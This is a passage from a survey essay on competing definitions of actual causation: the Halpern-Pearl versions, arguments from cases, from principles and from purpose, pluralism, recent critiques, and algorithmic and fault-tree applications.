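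The rows use the five-variable model of the rocks, the three-variable models of the fire and the two antidote stories, and a model of the lamp with one variable per switch. The railway model has one variable per track, which represents whether the train is on it. The graded verdict on the lamp is based on treating all three switch positions as equally normal.

Most writers on these cases want a yes for the match and for Suzy's throw, and a no for the other four. No definition in the table gives all six of these verdicts. The original and updated definitions each agree with them in two cases, and the network definition agrees in three. The modified definition also agrees in three, whether or not parts of causes count as causes, because counting them makes its verdict on the match right but its verdict on the unneeded antidote wrong. The graded definition gets only the lamp wrong, but all six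 of its verdicts depend on an ordering that the modeler supplies. Adding the normality clause to the modified definition would correct its verdict on the lamp but make its verdict on Suzy's throw uncertain.

### Arguing from cases

In most work on actual causation, an author describes a small story, reports what people would say about it, and rejects or repairs any definition that disagrees. Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010) object in *Actual Causation: A Stone Soup Essay* that this method generalizes from intuitions about a tiny share of the possible examples.

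A rough count supports them. If several yes-or-no factors act directly on one yes-or-no effect, and isomorphic cases count as one, there are 6 cases with two factors, 40 with three, 1,992 with four and 18,666,624 with five, the number of voters on the ranch. These totals include some cases in which a factor makes no difference. They leave out intermediate variables, such as whose rock hits the bottle, and variables with more than two values, such as the lamp's switches. Papers on actual causation keep returning to the same few dozen stories.

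Glymour and colleagues argue that the untested cases can't be assumed to behave like the tested ones, because larger numbers of causes create new puzzles. In Livengood's election, for example, adding a third candidate to the ballot changes the older HP definitions' verdicts.

Glymour and colleagues also see no reason to think that philosophers' judgments about such stories show how anyone ought to judge, and in 2010 there was little psychological research on whether those judgments match other people's. Psychologists have since done much of that research, but it hasn't made the method more reliable, because people's ratings vary with rules, habits and what the agents knew.

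The title comes from a folk tale in which a hungry traveller boils a stone in a pot of water and praises the soup, and villagers add vegetables and salt until there is a meal for everyone. The stone is presumably the simple idea that a cause makes a difference, and the added ingredients are the conditions that later authors have attached to it.

Each addition can undo an earlier result, as an example from Halpern's 2016 book shows. A and B each control a switch with two positions, and a light comes on if the switches match. A moves first, B copies A's choice, and the light comes on. Halpern thinks B's action caused this and A's did not. On the modified definition both are causes, since the light would be off if A's switch moved while B's stayed where it was. His normality clause and his grading do not distinguish them either. He therefore suggests also comparing how far each witness departs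 from what actually happened, judged partly by the number of interventions it takes. Changing B's switch takes one intervention, while changing A's and holding B's takes two, so B is the better cause.

Rosenberg and Glymour apply that count to the rock-throwing example. The witness for Suzy's throw takes two interventions, one to stop her throw and one to keep Billy's rock from hitting. Stopping both throws also takes two, and the resulting world is as much a witness for Billy's throw as for hers. The new rule therefore doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, although the modified definition alone does. The rule also penalizes a witness for every variable held at its actual value, which the modified definition was designed to allow.

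Cases have eliminated some definitions. Beckers reports that everyone now rejects the definition Pearl proposed before working with Halpern, and the lamp was among the examples that led Halpern to give up the updated version. But a case refutes a definition only if people agree on both the judgment about the case and how to model it. Five of the table's six rows contain an M, so a defender can usually attribute the failure to the model.

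Getting the examples right doesn't show that a definition is correct, either. In the paper that introduced the modified definition, Halpern says he would ideally prove a theorem showing that one version is right, but he knows of no convincing way to argue for that and thinks one can at best show that a definition is useful. He does prove that the three versions agree on but-for causes, though this is a modest requirement because the but-for test already handled those cases.

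Beckers is more pessimistic about the method than about the subject. He thinks there are too many examples, and even more intuitions about them, for the method to produce a satisfactory account. Glymour and colleagues are likewise skeptical of the standard methods, not of the possibility of a correct account.

Others still rely on cases. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther defend their theory by arguing that it agrees better with our causal judgments. They complain that the counterfactual approach has moved away from its core idea in response to successive counterexamples. The complaint is fair, but they also published seven definitions of their own between 2020 and 2025.

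### Starting from principles

Beckers instead starts from a general idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, and works out what it implies before considering any examples. That idea explains why his definition has the clauses it has. Almost the only reason to accept the AC2(b) clause of the updated Halpern-Pearl definition, by contrast, is that it gives better answers than the clause it replaced.

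Halpern and Pass defend the modified definition, which freezes some variables at their actual values. They admit that this seems ad hoc at first, but justify it with a different kind of example. Suppose a person's gender affects a lender's decision in two ways, through salary and through the lender's perception of the person's reliability. We might accept the first influence and object to the second. To isolate the influence through salary, we freeze perceived reliability at its actual value and ask how a change of gender would affect the decision. Freezing a variable is therefore a general way to study causation along one path, and is useful beyond the example of Suzy and Billy.

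The loan example doesn't fully justify the modified definition. In the example, we have a reason to freeze perceived reliability, and the result is a claim about one path. The modified definition lets us freeze any variables, and if Y depends on X under even one choice of frozen variables, X counts as a cause of Y without qualification.

Beckers's principle has a similar gap. It yields twelve definitions, and Beckers returns to the examples to choose among them.

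### Starting from what the concept is for

A second group of writers asks what people use the concept of actual causation for, and judges definitions by how well they would serve that purpose. Fischer's *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose* (2024) describes a shift toward these functional approaches, prompted by the lack of consensus. Writers who take this approach evaluate our intuitions instead of only describing them. Woodward, for instance, regards causal concepts as tools that we can assess by how well they serve our goals. One such goal is finding suitable targets for intervention, and Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that people single out causes for this reason.

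The goal of finding a target for intervention explains why we blame the red wire and not the black one, but not why nearly everyone agrees that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. Billy's rock was also on its way, so protecting the bottle would have required stopping both children. Someone looking for a target for intervention therefore has no reason to single out Suzy's throw. A defender could say that we also use causal claims to learn how things work. When we learn that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, we learn something about her rock and nothing about Billy's. Beckers's 2025 definition rests on a purpose of this kind, communicating and learning causal models.

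A definition of causation can serve more than one purpose, and different purposes can require opposite verdicts. Rosenberg and Glymour give an example in which a component X is stuck at 1, which sets Y to 1, and either of them is enough to set the output Z to 1. An engineer who wants Z to be 0 should replace X, because replacing Y alone changes nothing. The modified definition names X as the only cause, which is the right answer for a repair. The same equations describe a gang leader and an obedient follower who shot the victim. There the modified definition does not count the follower's shot as a cause of the death, which is the wrong answer for assigning blame.

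Making the follower less reliable doesn't help. Suppose he obeys only with some probability. Halpern handles probabilities by applying the definition to each deterministic case and adding up the probabilities of the cases where the event is a cause. If the follower obeys, his shot is still not a cause, and if he disobeys, he doesn't shoot. As Rosenberg and Glymour point out, the probability that he caused the death is therefore zero, however likely he was to refuse.

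### Accepting several concepts

If one definition can't serve both engineers and courts, perhaps there should be two. Hitchcock's *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) had already questioned the idea that causation is a single relation that either holds between two events or doesn't, an idea suggested by the usual metaphors of chains, bonds and cement.

In 2004 Hall distinguished two concepts of causation, dependence and production. An effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. A cause produces an effect if it helps to bring it about through a connected process. In his example, Billy flies escort for Suzy's bomber and shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. Suzy then bombs the target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but his shot does not help to produce it. In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's throw produces the shattering, but the shattering does not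 depend on her throw.

*Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* argues that the literature has widely confused the two concepts in its title, and traces the confusion to Lewis. When he refused to say that a slightly later shattering would have been a different shattering, he was no longer asking only whether the throw made a difference but also, in effect, whether it contributed. The paper uses the distinction to explain several puzzles, including overdetermination. Each of the two sources of the forest fire contributed to it but neither made a difference, so a definition that must give one answer will look wrong to some people.

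Fischer (2024), in *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, distinguishes total, path-changing and contributing causation. He argues that this distinction explains our intuitions about three thought experiments and guides action better than a unified account does. On the natural reading, a total cause is one on which the effect depends, a contributing cause makes a difference along one route when other things are held fixed, and a path-changing cause alters the route by which the effect comes about. The trainee assassin whose supervisor stands ready to shoot is then a cause of the death, although the death did not depend on him. Flipping the railway switch changes the train's route but makes no difference to its arrival, so people who disagree about whether the flip caused the arrival may both be right.

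Pluralism has trouble with the fire and the coffee because the match and the unneeded antidote occupy the same place in isomorphic models, so adding more concepts defined by the equations alone can't separate them. Hall's concept of production can, because the match started a burning process that reached the trees, while the antidote didn't act on any poison. But production relies on facts about physical processes that the equations leave out, so it needs an account of what counts as a connected process. Pluralism also needs a limit on the number of concepts, since otherwise one could answer every counterexample with a new one. Fischer's argument from the guidance of action provides the right sort of limit, but one must still say which actions matter.

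### The state of the debate in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers describe the question as open. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) calls the definition of general causation "mainly accepted" and that of actual causation "still under debate". *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes the same contrast and calls a universal definition of actual causation elusive. Icard also co-authored the formula based on necessity and sufficiency.

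Park and colleagues present the original, updated and modified HP definitions alongside the network definition, and argue that none of the four should be *the* definition. They base this on objections to two assumptions that all four share, not on new counterexamples.

The first is that the actual world and the imagined one have exactly the same background conditions, luck included. Their running example is a student who skips a revision class before an exam and fails. If we could replay the situation unchanged, this student would pass with a probability of about 0.18. If we forced the student to attend, the probability would be about 0.24. The four definitions cannot allow the 0.18, because under them the same context always gives the same result, so an unchanged replay must end in failure.

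The second assumption is that the same equations govern both what we observe and what would happen under interventions. In the example, attending the class slightly improves the chance of passing. But if students learn that they will pass whatever they do, none of them attends. Because attendance affects the result and the result affects attendance, Park and colleagues conclude that no structural causal model fits. We also can't tell from the observed results how students would respond to a guaranteed pass. Park and colleagues therefore consider inferring an actual cause from what we observe an ill-posed problem, unless we add assumptions about how observation and intervention are related.

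The loop seems avoidable, because the guarantee comes before the class and the mark comes after it. A model could have a separate variable for each, and then no variable would affect itself. The point about luck is harder to answer. Halpern treats luck as part of the context, but that assumes there is a fact about how the exam would have gone, even where nothing in the world determines it.

Park and colleagues also say that the existing definitions answer the wrong question, because asking whether the outcome would still have occurred if we had intervened is not the same as asking what caused it. Counterfactual theorists since Lewis have held that the second question reduces to suitable versions of the first, so this objection states the disagreement without settling it. None of these objections affects the table, because the stories stipulate the equations and the background, but they matter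 when someone has to build a model from data. Park and colleagues offer no replacement and leave the search for better assumptions to future work.

Halpern died in February 2026, aged 72. The Cornell Daily Sun's *A Renaissance Man* (2026) reports that he had taught at Cornell since 1996. He co-wrote the first two versions of the definition and wrote the third alone, so any further revision will have to come from Pearl or others.

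### Agreement on use

Computer scientists have largely settled on using the modified definition for practical reasons, though which definition is correct remains an open question. Halpern and Pass chose it because it is the simplest to state and the easiest to work with and generalize. They preferred the HP approach to its rivals partly because it has been the most influential, "judging by Google scholar citations". Woydt and colleagues, whose algorithm lists every cause of an event, cite the modified definition's conceptual clarity and lower complexity. It also suits their algorithm because the frozen variables keep their actual values, so testing AC2 takes a single check of whether a combination belongs to a set computed in advance.

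Reyd and colleagues also adopt this definition, though they note that it leaves out normality, degrees of responsibility, relevance and the contrast with what people expected. Their main algorithm uses an approximate search for causes. It needs only a way to test whether the effect would still occur after a given intervention and a rough score for how close the intervention came to preventing the effect. It therefore works even on a simulator without explicit equations. At each step it keeps only the most promising interventions, and users can trade speed for accuracy.

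Researchers have also carried the modified definition, or ideas close to it, into other formal systems:

- *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) applies it to abstract argumentation, which studies networks of arguments that attack one another and works out which of them to accept. One argument can be a cause of another's acceptance even if the second would have been accepted anyway, provided that a third argument stays rejected, as it actually was.
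- *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) restates a definition equivalent to Halpern's in acyclic models. It keeps the equations but uses Lewis-style counterfactuals instead of interventions, so one no longer has to search for a set of variables to freeze.
- *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) defines causes for a logic of actions, following Lewis closely and the modified definition to some extent.

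Not everyone has settled on the modified version. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, apply all three versions to fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to break a system's failure down into combinations of smaller failures. Nobody had done this systematically before. Their example is a lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. Members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring an online doorbell when they see fish, and the operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Engineers normally use such a tree to list the smallest combinations of failures that would stop the system, here "electricity" and "public and operator". Caltais and colleagues use it to ask why a system actually failed.

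Caltais and colleagues classify the causes under each version of the definition and find that the versions form a spectrum. The original gives the most weight to how the tree is drawn, and the modified version considers only which combinations of failures stop the system. Two trees that agree on every combination can therefore give different causes. Suppose that the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is watching. The lock fails if the electricity fails or if both the public and the operator miss the fish, which is the prisoner's equation with the electricity in place of C's shot. If the tree has a node for "nobody raises the alarm", the public's failure is not a cause under any version. If the tree is redrawn without that node, so that the lock fails when the electricity or the public fails and the electricity or the operator fails, the public's failure becomes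 a cause under the original version but not under the other two. Caltais and colleagues regard this sensitivity as an advantage, because the nodes of a tree stand for real events and subsystems. Here it looks like a flaw, since the operator was there to raise the alarm.

Their results also weaken one practical argument for the modified version. In causal models generally, the modified version is easier to compute with than the updated one. In fault trees, however, deciding whether something is a cause is NP-complete under the original and modified versions but takes only polynomial time under the updated one.

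Simplicity, speed and popularity are good reasons to build software on a definition, but they don't show that its verdicts are right. In the example of the river that 80 kilograms of pollutant will poison, an algorithm that uses the modified definition leaves company B off its list of causes, though courts would typically want B included.
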